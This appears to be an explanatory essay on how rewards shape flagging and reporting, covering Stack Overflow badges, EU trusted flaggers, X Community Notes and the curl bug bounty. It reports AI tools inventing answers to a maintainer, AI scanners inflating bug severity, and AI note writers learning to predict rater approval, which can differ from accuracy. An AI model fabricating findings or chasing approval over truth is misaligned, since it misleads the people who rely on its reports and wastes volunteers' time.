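Some reviewers objected to the audits. A few disagreed with the "right" answer, and at least one stopped reviewing. Another wrote that they were tempted to reject any edit that looked odd at first glance, because it was probably a test. Every audit in the suggested-edit queue was a bad edit, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have passed them all. Test items need to include good work as well as bad, or they push reviewers toward rejecting too much instead of too little.

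### How much badges change behaviour

*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of two other Stack Overflow badges more carefully. Both were for voting on posts, and one required 600 votes on questions. For each badge, the researchers aligned users by the day they earned it and counted their actions in the 60 days before and after.

Users voted substantially more as they approached the badge, then almost immediately returned to near their usual level after earning it. In the days before they earned the badge for question votes, they also voted less on answers, so some of the extra effort was diverted from similar work that didn't count toward the badge, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

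Part of the rise is a statistical illusion, as Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, showed. People are more likely to cross a threshold on a day when they happen to be busy. If someone's daily votes vary at random and the badge requires many votes, the expected number on the day of the badge is

mean + variance / mean

Suppose a user who doesn't care about badges casts 10 votes on half of all days and none on the rest, for an average of 5 a day. The user can only reach the badge on an active day, so that day will have 10 votes, double the average.

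Hoernle and colleagues fitted a model to 6,916 people who earned the badge for question votes between 2017 and 2019. About 21% voted much more before earning the badge and nearly stopped afterward. About 42% did not respond to the badge, and the rest fell in between. In a separate survey of 70 users, only 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) likewise found that the effect of badges differs between types of user.

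The people who earned this badge were only 0.18% of the site's voters, but they cast 38% of all votes. If flaggers are similar, a reward could change a large share of the flags even if it didn't affect most flaggers. Neither study measured whether the extra votes were good, because a vote has no right answer to check against.

Weibo's quota worked much like a badge threshold, so its supervisors may have hurried to reach 200 flags and then slowed down, unless they were trying to win a prize. Only the analogy supports this inference, because Weibo published no counts by date or by supervisor.

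### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

The European Union gives reliable flaggers priority instead of points or money. Under its Digital Services Act, anyone can send a platform a notice about content they believe is illegal, but Article 22 requires platforms to prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers". The EU took this idea from YouTube's programme, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. National regulators grant the status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and flag accurately. Regulators can suspend or withdraw it if an organisation's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

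Trusted flagger status brings no funding. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers, whose workloads had grown but whose resources had not. One had spent more than 200 hours on its application for the status. In the threshold formula, such an organisation earns no money for a valid notice and risks its status if too many of its notices are bad, so it should report only when it is fairly sure, and it may report too little.

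According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), ordinary users sent 653,888 notices in the first half of 2025, and Facebook removed or restricted content in response to 19% of them. Trusted flaggers sent 401, and Facebook acted on 79%. The trusted-flagger figures leave out another 339 notices because of a technical fault, and none of those led to action. Meta couldn't tell whether they concerned Facebook or Instagram. If they all concerned Facebook, the trusted flaggers' rate would drop to 43%.

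The two groups also flagged different things. Almost two thirds of the trusted flaggers' 401 notices concerned fraud and scams, and Facebook acted on 87% of those and 66% of the rest. Priority made little difference to speed, as the median time to act was 8.4 hours for trusted flaggers' notices and 9.2 hours for all notices.

Confirmation rates also vary widely among trusted flaggers. The French organisation Point de Contact sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and platforms removed 97% of the content, according to Better Internet for Kids. For intimate images shared without consent, the rate was 64%, according to INHOPE, a network of reporting hotlines. Another French trusted flagger, e-Enfance (2026), found that more than half of the content it flagged on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook stayed online, as did nearly three quarters of what it flagged on X. A low confirmation rate could mean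 the flags were poor or the platform wrongly rejected good ones. Sekwenz and colleagues found that platforms' priorities often differ from those of trusted flaggers, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

Article 23 of the EU Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend the handling of notices from anyone who often sends manifestly unfounded ones. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) explains that offenders usually get a written warning first and that a suspension lasts up to six months. In the first half of 2025, Google received about 1.69 million notices and suspended 67 users for unfounded ones, or about one suspension for every 25,000 notices.

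That penalty looks very light because the law aims at obvious and repeated abuse, not at ordinary mistakes. Facebook took no action on four out of five notices from users, and most of those users presumably believed what they reported. Google used the same article much more often against people who appealed its decisions, and suspended 40,355 users of Google Shopping for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints.

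Google received only 28 notices from trusted flaggers in those six months. This could be because the reporting threshold was high or because some organisations used other channels. YouTube still runs its own priority programme, one of 47 voluntary schemes that a European Commission study identified (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*).

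### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of pay

The confirmation rates are weak evidence that paying people improves their flags. Weibo confirmed 99% of its paid supervisors' flags, while Facebook confirmed 19% of its unpaid users' flags. But the supervisors were looking for pornography on behalf of a company under political pressure to delete it, and the Facebook users were mostly complaining about defamation, copyright and other legal matters that are harder to judge. Point de Contact's confirmation rate was almost as high as that of Weibo's supervisors, without any payment per flag.

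People also had motives other than the rewards. Some who applied to be Weibo supervisors may have wanted to help the government or remove pornography. YouTube users who earned points gained more power over other people's videos, which might attract someone with a grudge. Stack Overflow's reviewers cared about the site as well as their badges, and trusted flaggers were already pursuing their missions before the law gave them that title. X's Community Notes, whose contributors add context to misleading posts, also rewards people with standing instead of money.

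The Stack Overflow case comes closest to showing that the reward itself had an effect, because careless reviewing became conspicuous soon after the badges appeared, and the badges gave reviewers an obvious reason for it. But the evidence is still only users' accounts of what happened and in what order. A proper test would offer payment to randomly chosen flaggers and have independent reviewers judge a sample of flagged and unflagged posts without knowing who had been paid.

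## Community Notes: contributors who earn standing instead of money

Weibo and YouTube released little more than totals about their reward schemes. X, formerly Twitter, publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code of Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking system, so outside researchers can study how contributors respond to its rewards. Contributors are volunteers who write short notes on posts they consider misleading, in effect flagging the post and giving a reason. Other contributors rate each note, and X shows it to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Contributors who do well gain privileges within the system.

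Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it showed the notes that the most contributors had rated helpful, but contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Twitter therefore replaced the count with a "bridging" algorithm.

### How a note gets shown

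A rater marks a note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the equation that the algorithm fits to these ratings:

r_un ≈ μ + h_u + i_n + f_u·g_n

Here r_un is rater u's rating of note n, and μ is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept h_u measures how generous the rater generally is. The viewpoint factors f_u and g_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, and their product is large when the two match. The note intercept i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for. X shows the note if i_n reaches 0.4, and labels it Not Helpful if i_n falls below −0.05.

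The algorithm uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. It chooses all the numbers together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. People who keep liking the same notes end up with similar viewpoint factors. The method is called matrix factorisation because it reduces a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes to a few numbers for each rater and each note.

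Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and they fall into two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. Forty people rate each of two notes.

| | Helpful ratings, camp +1 | Helpful ratings, camp −1 | Helpful overall | g_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Broadly liked note | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0 | 0.45 |

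The one-sided note has more support, but viewpoint explains nearly all of it. The note's intercept is only 0.10, so X doesn't show it. The other note passes. This example leaves out the penalty that pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings before X shows it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

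### What contributors can earn and lose

New contributors can only rate notes. Twitter started them with a Rating Impact score of zero and let them write notes once it reached five. The score rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually gets and falls when it doesn't. Community Notes generally counts a rating only if the contributor made it before the note had a status, so contributors can't wait for the result and copy it, though they can still try to guess it.

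Writers have a second score, Writing Impact, which rises with Helpful notes and falls with Not Helpful ones. Community Notes considers this score when choosing which notes to show raters. This exposure is valuable because more than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer than 10 ratings. "Top writers" get further priority and can see which posts users want notes on, but only 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 had qualified.

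A writer loses the right to write notes if three of their last five were judged Not Helpful. Notes that never get a verdict don't count towards the three. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025, since updated with data to June 2026), Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford found that 9.4% of notes written since the start of 2024 were Helpful and 87.1% still needed more ratings, which leaves 3.5% judged Not Helpful. If every note ran that risk independently, the chance that three or more of a given five would be judged Not Helpful is about 1 in 2,500. The rule rarely affects ordinary contributors and mostly restrains people whose notes raters regularly reject.

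AI accounts have been able to write notes since September 2025, under a stricter rule. X calculates their success rate by subtracting the number of Not Helpful notes from the number of Helpful ones, then dividing by the number of recent notes that have a verdict or at least 10 ratings. This rate determines how many notes an established AI writer can submit.

| Success rate | Maximum notes per day |
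|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The first row shows the average for human writers, who don't face these limits. Among their notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful.

This formula gives an AI writer a strong reason to choose safe targets. A writer with a 15% success rate can submit 200 notes a day and, if they all get enough ratings to count, gain a net 30 Helpful notes. If it moves a fifth of its notes to contested posts, where they get plenty of ratings but never a verdict, its success rate falls to 12% and its daily limit to 110. It then gains a net total of about 13 Helpful notes a day.

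There is some evidence that the rewards improve quality. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that in December 2022 Community Notes said making new contributors earn the right to write notes had raised average note quality so much that it would apply the rule to everyone. That is the platform's own before-and-after comparison, and it presumably measured quality by contributors' ratings. Medical professionals later checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate, but without a matching check of notes from before the rule, this doesn't show that the rule was responsible.

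### Rating to match the expected result

A rater who wants to reach a score of five does best by predicting a note's final status, even when they privately disagree with it, so the score rewards agreement with peers. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for effects of this incentive by running the published algorithm on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. They compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022, a date shortly after Twitter introduced Rating Impact.

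Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 before the change to 0.53 after it. The share of all raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. People who had been rating before the change also shifted more towards the majority over the following months than people who joined after it.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. But the correlation would also fall if people had started to judge notes more on their merits and less on their politics, as Twitter wanted. The data contain no independent measure of note quality that could distinguish the two explanations. Twitter also relaxed its definition of "Helpful" around the same time, and it let many more people into the program after Elon Musk bought the company that October. New raters change everyone's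 viewpoint factor, because the algorithm estimates the factors from all the ratings.

The researchers also built a model of what conformity would do to the scores. In it, a contributor reports

a = ρ·r* + (1 − ρ)·m

where r* is the contributor's private judgement, m is the result they expect, and ρ is the weight they put on their own judgement. Someone who privately rates a note 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8 and weights the two equally will report 0.5. The researchers assume that ρ is lower for more controversial notes. They prove that if everyone reports honestly, the algorithm's estimate of a note's helpfulness approaches the true value as raters and notes accumulate. If people conform, some estimates settle on wrong values, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct them.

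They propose giving more weight to consistent raters, whether or not they agree with the majority. The algorithm would fit the equation once, measure how far each rater's ratings scatter around its predictions, and fit it again with less weight on erratic raters. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 6%. The researchers haven't tested how contributors would respond to this rule. It might create a new problem, because somebody who clicks "Helpful" on everything is also fairly consistent.

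### Which posts attract notes

Contributors had political motives before they had scores to protect. Allen, Martel and Rand found, in a 2022 study of Birdwatch published before Rating Impact existed, that contributors were more likely to judge political opponents' posts negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Mohammadi and colleagues summarise this work as showing that partisanship often predicted a contributor's judgement better than the content did.

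Partisan motives may also be useful. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martel and others in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as less political contributors did, with no notable loss of quality. An unpaid motive can increase flagging without lowering precision, although it may draw more scrutiny to one side's posts than to the other's.

Rating Impact could have discouraged contributors from writing about controversial subjects, where a note's final status is harder to predict. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared posts on divisive topics, such as national politics and international conflict, with posts on less divisive ones. Before October 2022, about 6% of the posts in each group received a first note that became Helpful. Afterwards, the share rose to 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for the others.

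That gap is weak evidence of avoidance, because a relaxed standard for "Helpful" would let through more notes that nobody strongly opposed. A better test is what people chose to rate. Between the 12 weeks before the change and the 12 weeks after it, raters in the smaller camp reduced the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The relaxed standard doesn't obviously explain this, so avoidance seems more likely here, but the influx of new contributors could have affected the comparison.

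The scoring rule keeps many notes on contested posts hidden even if no contributors avoid those posts. The post with the most notes in the first four years was Donald Trump's police mugshot with a caption alleging election interference. It received 90 notes, and none became Helpful. Over those four years, contributors wrote 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. 8.3% of the notes became Helpful, and 13.55% of the posts received a Helpful note. Helpful notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, after many people had already seen the posts.

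These figures don't measure recall, because some of the remaining posts were accurate and needed no note. Contributors also write notes that argue against adding a note to a post. But even a good note may go unrated if it is hard to assess. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wack, Warren and Alam, which found that raters were less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research.

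Some contributors repeatedly write notes on the same kinds of posts. One account wrote 33,186 notes, about 2% of the total over those four years, on impersonation attempts and cryptocurrency scams, and always linked to the same antivirus website. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect automation. Many of these warnings may have been correct, but the account shows how much one person or program can inflate a count of notes by repeating a standard message.

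The top 1% of authors have also written 36% of helpful notes since 2024. Seeing a note published may encourage people to continue, but the evidence is uncertain. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold of 0.4, since luck largely decides which side such notes fall on. They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%, but the margin of error ran from a 3-point fall to a 24-point rise. When a fault briefly hid all notes in May 2025, the number of active contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, though some of those who carried on may not have noticed the fault.

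### Notes that cost creators money

X pays some creators a share of its advertising revenue. In October 2023 Musk announced that any post corrected by Community Notes would no longer qualify (Fortune, 2023). He wanted to reward accuracy over sensationalism. Contributors still earned nothing, but anyone with a grudge against a creator could now reduce that creator's income by getting a note onto a post, and creators had a financial reason to keep notes off their posts.

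In March 2026, X introduced a rule that creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI lose 90 days of revenue, and repeat offenders lose it permanently, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). X uses Community Notes as one of the signals to find such videos, as The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* explains. A single note can therefore lead to a creator losing 90 days of revenue, where previously it cost them the revenue from one post.

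People who aren't contributors can also ask for notes. Community Notes' *Request a Community Note* sets an initial limit of five requests a day. The limit may rise if the requests lead to Helpful notes and fall if people don't think the posts need notes. This discourages indiscriminate requests, but a person who requests notes only on a rival's misleading posts could keep a good record, which may be fine if the posts really are misleading.

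Musk predicted that attempts to use notes as a weapon would be "immediately obvious" because the code was public. Most of the documented campaigns are attempts to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the account Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its Helpful status after about 24 hours. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 other appeals by this channel and another.

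The appeal may not have caused the change, since notes can lose their status as ordinary ratings come in. The channels may also have been protecting their reputations rather than their revenue. But the tactic could work. In a study cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, Truong and others ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings and found that even a small share of biased raters could keep helpful notes hidden. Nobody seems to have measured whether requests for notes or campaigns against them increased after the revenue rule.

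### AI writers that learn from the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li and colleagues, some of whom run Community Notes, proposed letting both people and AI models write notes but having only people rate them. Developers would then use the ratings to train the models to write notes that people find helpful, which the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

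AI accounts quickly came to write a large share of the notes. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that in June 2026 the company's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of Helpful notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

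If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, everyone else's Helpful notes fell by at least a tenth over the year, although Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. AI may not have caused the drop, because human writers were already becoming less likely to stay. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

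In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker compared their own AI writer with human contributors. Raters judged 1.1% of the AI notes Not Helpful, against 4.1% of human notes. However, 18% of the human notes became Helpful, a larger share than for the AI notes. Neither comparison isolates quality, because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers the chance of any verdict. The AI writer still had a higher share of Helpful notes than 85% of individual human writers. It can outperform most individuals but trail human writers as a group because a few people write a large part of the successful notes, while most never have one published.

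The Community Writer uses past ratings at almost every stage, and its models together do much the same job as a reward model. One model predicts which posts will receive a Helpful note. A version of X's Grok model, trained on Community Notes data, drafts the text, and another predicts whether raters will like it. A further model checks the first ratings and can delete a note after only three if it looks likely to fail.

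These models learn to predict approval, which can differ from accuracy. If raters vote for the result they expect, or skip claims that are hard to check, the models will learn from those habits as well as from the raters' good judgement. No study has yet shown this happening, and the best data on conformity come from 2022 and 2023, before AI systems began writing notes.

In June 2026 the largest list of posts available to AI writers included 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes. The first model then removed posts it classed as unpromising, which lowered the share to 55.8%. This filter discarded about a quarter of the listed posts on which a person wrote a Helpful note. Some of these may have had too few readers to attract 10 ratings quickly. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on fast-changing topics and ones that require nuanced knowledge.

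People can still write notes on posts the AI system skips, as long as enough contributors remain. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 30% had no AI note and 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues infer from the 42% that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some people may never have looked at those posts. Either way, later models will learn increasingly from ratings of notes that earlier models wrote to win approval.

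## The curl bug bounty, 2019 to 2026

Unlike Community Notes, which rewards contributors with standing, the free software project curl paid cash for reports of security flaws. It stopped paying after almost seven years but kept accepting reports. This change was a natural experiment, meaning that it happened without anyone setting up a study. The effect of ending the rewards is hard to isolate, though, because curl moved its reporting to a different website at the same time, and AI tools for finding bugs improved greatly over the following months. Nearly all the figures come from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and is still one of its lead developers.

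Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and Stenberg's *The pressure* puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. A team judges every security report. According to Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*, the team had six members in October 2026, and they were not paid for this work.

### What the bounty bought

The bounty opened in April 2019 on the platform HackerOne. At first it paid a few hundred dollars per flaw out of donations. Later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from companies, covered the rewards. By October 2024 a low-severity flaw earned roughly $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. The bounty paid for each finding that qualified as a security flaw and paid nothing for ordinary bugs.

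The fund also gave curl 20% of the money for each bounty, so the checkers had a small reason to accept doubtful reports. They still rejected most reports. Of the 477 received up to October 2024, they confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities. Another 92 (19%) described ordinary bugs, and 311 (65%) described neither. The bounty paid 27 people a total of $84,260, including $29,620 to Harry Sintonen for 25 flaws. Stenberg considered it an undisputed success.

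Bad reports did little harm in those years. Some came from people Stenberg calls "luck-seekers", who ran a scanner over the code or the website and sent in whatever it produced. The team could dismiss most of these within minutes. HackerOne lowered a reporter's reputation score when the team closed a report as "not applicable", but not when it closed one as "informative", a label for things like ordinary bugs, so some reporters argued for "informative".

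### False reports that took hours to disprove

AI made false reports harder to spot. In December 2023 a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a buffer overflow, a type of memory error that attackers can sometimes exploit. The report was neat, detailed and in good English, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, then asked the user where it was. After asking several more questions and getting made-up answers, he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that an AI system had written the replies. The code was experimental and not covered by the bounty, so the report couldn't have earned any money, though the user may not have known that.

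In 2025 such reports became common. By early July the project was receiving about two reports a week, of which about 20% were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless AI-generated reports, and only about 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). Obvious slop can't explain the whole fall from 15%, because removing it would leave about 5 genuine reports in every 80, or about 6%. Stenberg thinks AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but that they hid it better.

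The influx of reports got worse towards the end of 2025. In one December week, HackerOne users sent twelve reports and the team confirmed none, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, one of his weekly emails. The next week they sent nine, of which the team confirmed one, and the longest was 736 lines long, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. In January 2026, seven arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, Stenberg said in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026).

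The additional reports brought few additional vulnerabilities. *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, by Stenberg (under his username, bagder), put the number confirmed by spring 2025 at 78. When the bounty ended in January 2026, the total was 87, for over $100,000 in rewards. That is nine more in about nine months, much the same rate as before. People paid for each planet they marked also submitted more without finding more.

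Stenberg also suggested that researchers might have found all the easy vulnerabilities in the first five years. But people found dozens more in 2026, so plenty remained for anyone with good enough tools.

### Inflated claims and the entry fee

Stenberg also complained about reporters who tried to turn whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability. They would argue at length about its seriousness but rarely help to fix it. This problem predated the AI reports. In 2024 he said it was normal for a researcher to rate a flaw several degrees worse than the team did, and the team sometimes set the rating against the researcher's will. A high rating paid almost ten times as much as a low one, and a reporter who persuaded the team that a bug was a vulnerability could get $500 instead of nothing.

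Some of these disputes were close calls. In March 2022 a reporter showed that a malicious server could make curl run in a pointless loop until the transfer timed out, and curl had no time limit by default. Stenberg decided this was an annoying bug but not a vulnerability, because a server could already keep such a transfer waiting forever. The reporter disagreed. Finding a vulnerability in curl earns a security researcher money, and it also counts as an achievement because the software is so well known.

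Many people suggested charging a small fee for each report. Unlike Cantina's deposit, the fee would also have cost honest reporters money. Stenberg rejected the idea because collecting payments from many countries is complicated, refunds and disputed charges would create more work, and a fee would discourage some people with real findings, but he didn't rule out charging one later. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack, a technology news site, that there were ways to deal with AI-written reports without ending bounties, but that open-source projects might find those methods harder to use.

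The project already banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent AI slop, but this evidently didn't deter enough of them. Bans work poorly when most reporters are strangers using pseudonyms. With a $500 reward for even a minor flaw, a report that takes minutes to generate is worth sending when it is very unlikely to earn it.

### After the rewards ended

The project stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. It also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws through GitHub, which hosts its code. Within two weeks, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted that fewer reports were arriving, though some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. The project received eight reports in its month on GitHub and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. In January it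 had received twenty well before the end of the month.

GitHub turned out to be a poor fit, partly because the team couldn't publish invalid reports there or label them as slop. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. New reports came in at once, as if people had been waiting for the HackerOne inbox to reopen.

By mid-March no reporter had asked about the missing reward (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*). In April a report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%. Almost every report now involved AI, but slop was no longer a problem. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four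 to five times the 2024 rate.

| Period | Reward | Reporting site | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | about 6 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | about 2 a week by July, 12 in one December week | under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 8 in the month | 1 of 8 |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | about 36 a month | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 in the week | 1 of 7 |

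At April's rate, the unpaid programme would have yielded five or six confirmed vulnerabilities a month. The bounty had yielded about one.

That was good for curl's users but exhausting for the team. Stenberg spent almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife said she was concerned about his hours. The project refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, a break it called the "summer of bliss" (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The team feared that a month's backlog would arrive when submissions reopened. The first report came within 30 minutes, but only seven came that week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

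### Money, a change of website or better tools

Stenberg suspected that money was a major reason for the false reports, so he ended the bounty to remove the incentive. The best evidence for his view is that reports fell sharply in February. AI tools had hardly become worse that month, so a change in the tools can't explain the drop.

The burst of unpaid reports when HackerOne reopened suggests that the change of website caused at least part of February's fall. Some people who had always used HackerOne may not have noticed the new address or bothered to use it, a possibility Stenberg raised himself before moving back. The February reports also don't show that quality improved after payments ended. One confirmed report in eight looks better than one in twenty, but if each report had only a 5% chance of being real, there would still be a 34% chance of at least one real report among eight.

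Comparing the paid and unpaid periods on HackerOne avoids the effect of a change in website. More reports arrived in the unpaid period, and the confirmation rate was about three times as high as in 2025. If people had sent reports mainly for money, volume should have stayed low. The improvement in quality is consistent with the reward having attracted careless reporters, but the AI tools had also improved by then.

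The bounty's early years also count against the simplest version of Stenberg's explanation. Rewards were similar in 2024, when about 15% of reports were real, and in 2025, when under 5% were. The difference was that AI had made plausible reports easy to write. Money may have mattered much more once each attempt took so little effort.

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply, while the others' stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Reporters could use the same AI systems and earn money on those projects too, so bounties and AI together don't explain the difference. Stenberg didn't know why curl was different. Its fame may have drawn more people. It is also written in C, where memory errors are a well-known risk, so an AI system can easily allege one. Neither explanation has been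 tested.

Better tools are the most convincing explanation for the higher quality of reports in spring 2026. When a reader asked what curl had changed to get better reports in March, Stenberg, writing as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His reply omits that March was also the first month in which HackerOne users could report curl flaws but not earn money for them. But in an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, told him they saw the same trend. Ruby is a telling case because it was among the paying projects that had no surge in 2025. The end of curl's bounty is unlikely to have improved reports to so many other projects.

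In October 2025 the curl team finished checking 809 potential issues from two AI security tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% were real problems that it fixed, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Thirteen months later, 41 of the 45 vulnerabilities claimed by another AI scanner, or 91%, were real problems, though most of those were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The first batch was reported to a looser standard, since its items were only potential issues, but such a large gap probably reflects better tools as well.

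The cost of running those tools may matter too. When several days passed without a report in late April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, wondered whether there was some truth in the jokes that higher AI prices were the reason. A few days without reports are weak evidence, but if reports cost more to produce, people would need a stronger reason to submit one.

Most likely, the ease of writing reports with AI and the prospect of a reward together produced much of the 2025 surge, the change of website deepened the fall in February, and better tools led to the good reports in the spring. It is still unknown whether the slop would have disappeared if curl had kept paying. Projects that received a lot of slop and kept paying for reports could help answer this, but Stenberg's poll didn't separate paying projects from the rest.

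Ending the rewards didn't stop people from finding vulnerabilities. The two releases in September and October 2026 contained 33 security fixes, compared with the 87 vulnerabilities found through the bounty in almost seven years. Rewards might still have brought in more. But people need less money to search for vulnerabilities when AI reduces the work, and AI companies now do some of the searching for their own reasons.

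### Overclaiming without a reward

The most detailed evidence of overclaiming in 2026 comes from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans the code of important open-source projects with AI and tells them what it finds. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a curl maintainer signed the project up in late October, and on 5 November Anthropic sent an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one medium and the other 44 low.

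| The curl team's verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Plainly wrong | 1 |

All five confirmed vulnerabilities were low-severity, including the one Anthropic had rated medium. The plainly wrong claim got the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but thought they classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

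An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar outcome. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) described the scan, which covered 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one. According to SecurityWeek, three of the other four were issues already described in the documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

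No bounty was at stake in either scan, so a reward per finding can't have caused these exaggerations. Stenberg thinks AI models, like people, are bad at telling when a bug is a vulnerability. An AI scanner may correctly report that code misbehaves but be wrong about whether this could hurt anyone. Many recent reports involved strange combinations of curl's options that no real program was likely to use.

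Reporters were therefore inventing fewer faults but still overstating how serious the real ones were. Up to October 2024, 65% of reports described neither a vulnerability nor a bug, and 19% described ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs, and if the team confirmed another 15% or so as vulnerabilities, about 42% described neither. Of the scanner's claims, 80% were ordinary bugs.

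The scanner's confirmation rate was low partly because the curl team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now counted more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. The team might have confirmed more of the 45 claims a year earlier, so the scanner's 11% isn't directly comparable with April's 15 to 16%.

Human reporters also overstated the severity of problems. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. If researchers were just bad at judging severity, some of their ratings should have been too low. Researchers may exaggerate to gain attention or credit, or come to believe in a flaw they have spent days investigating.

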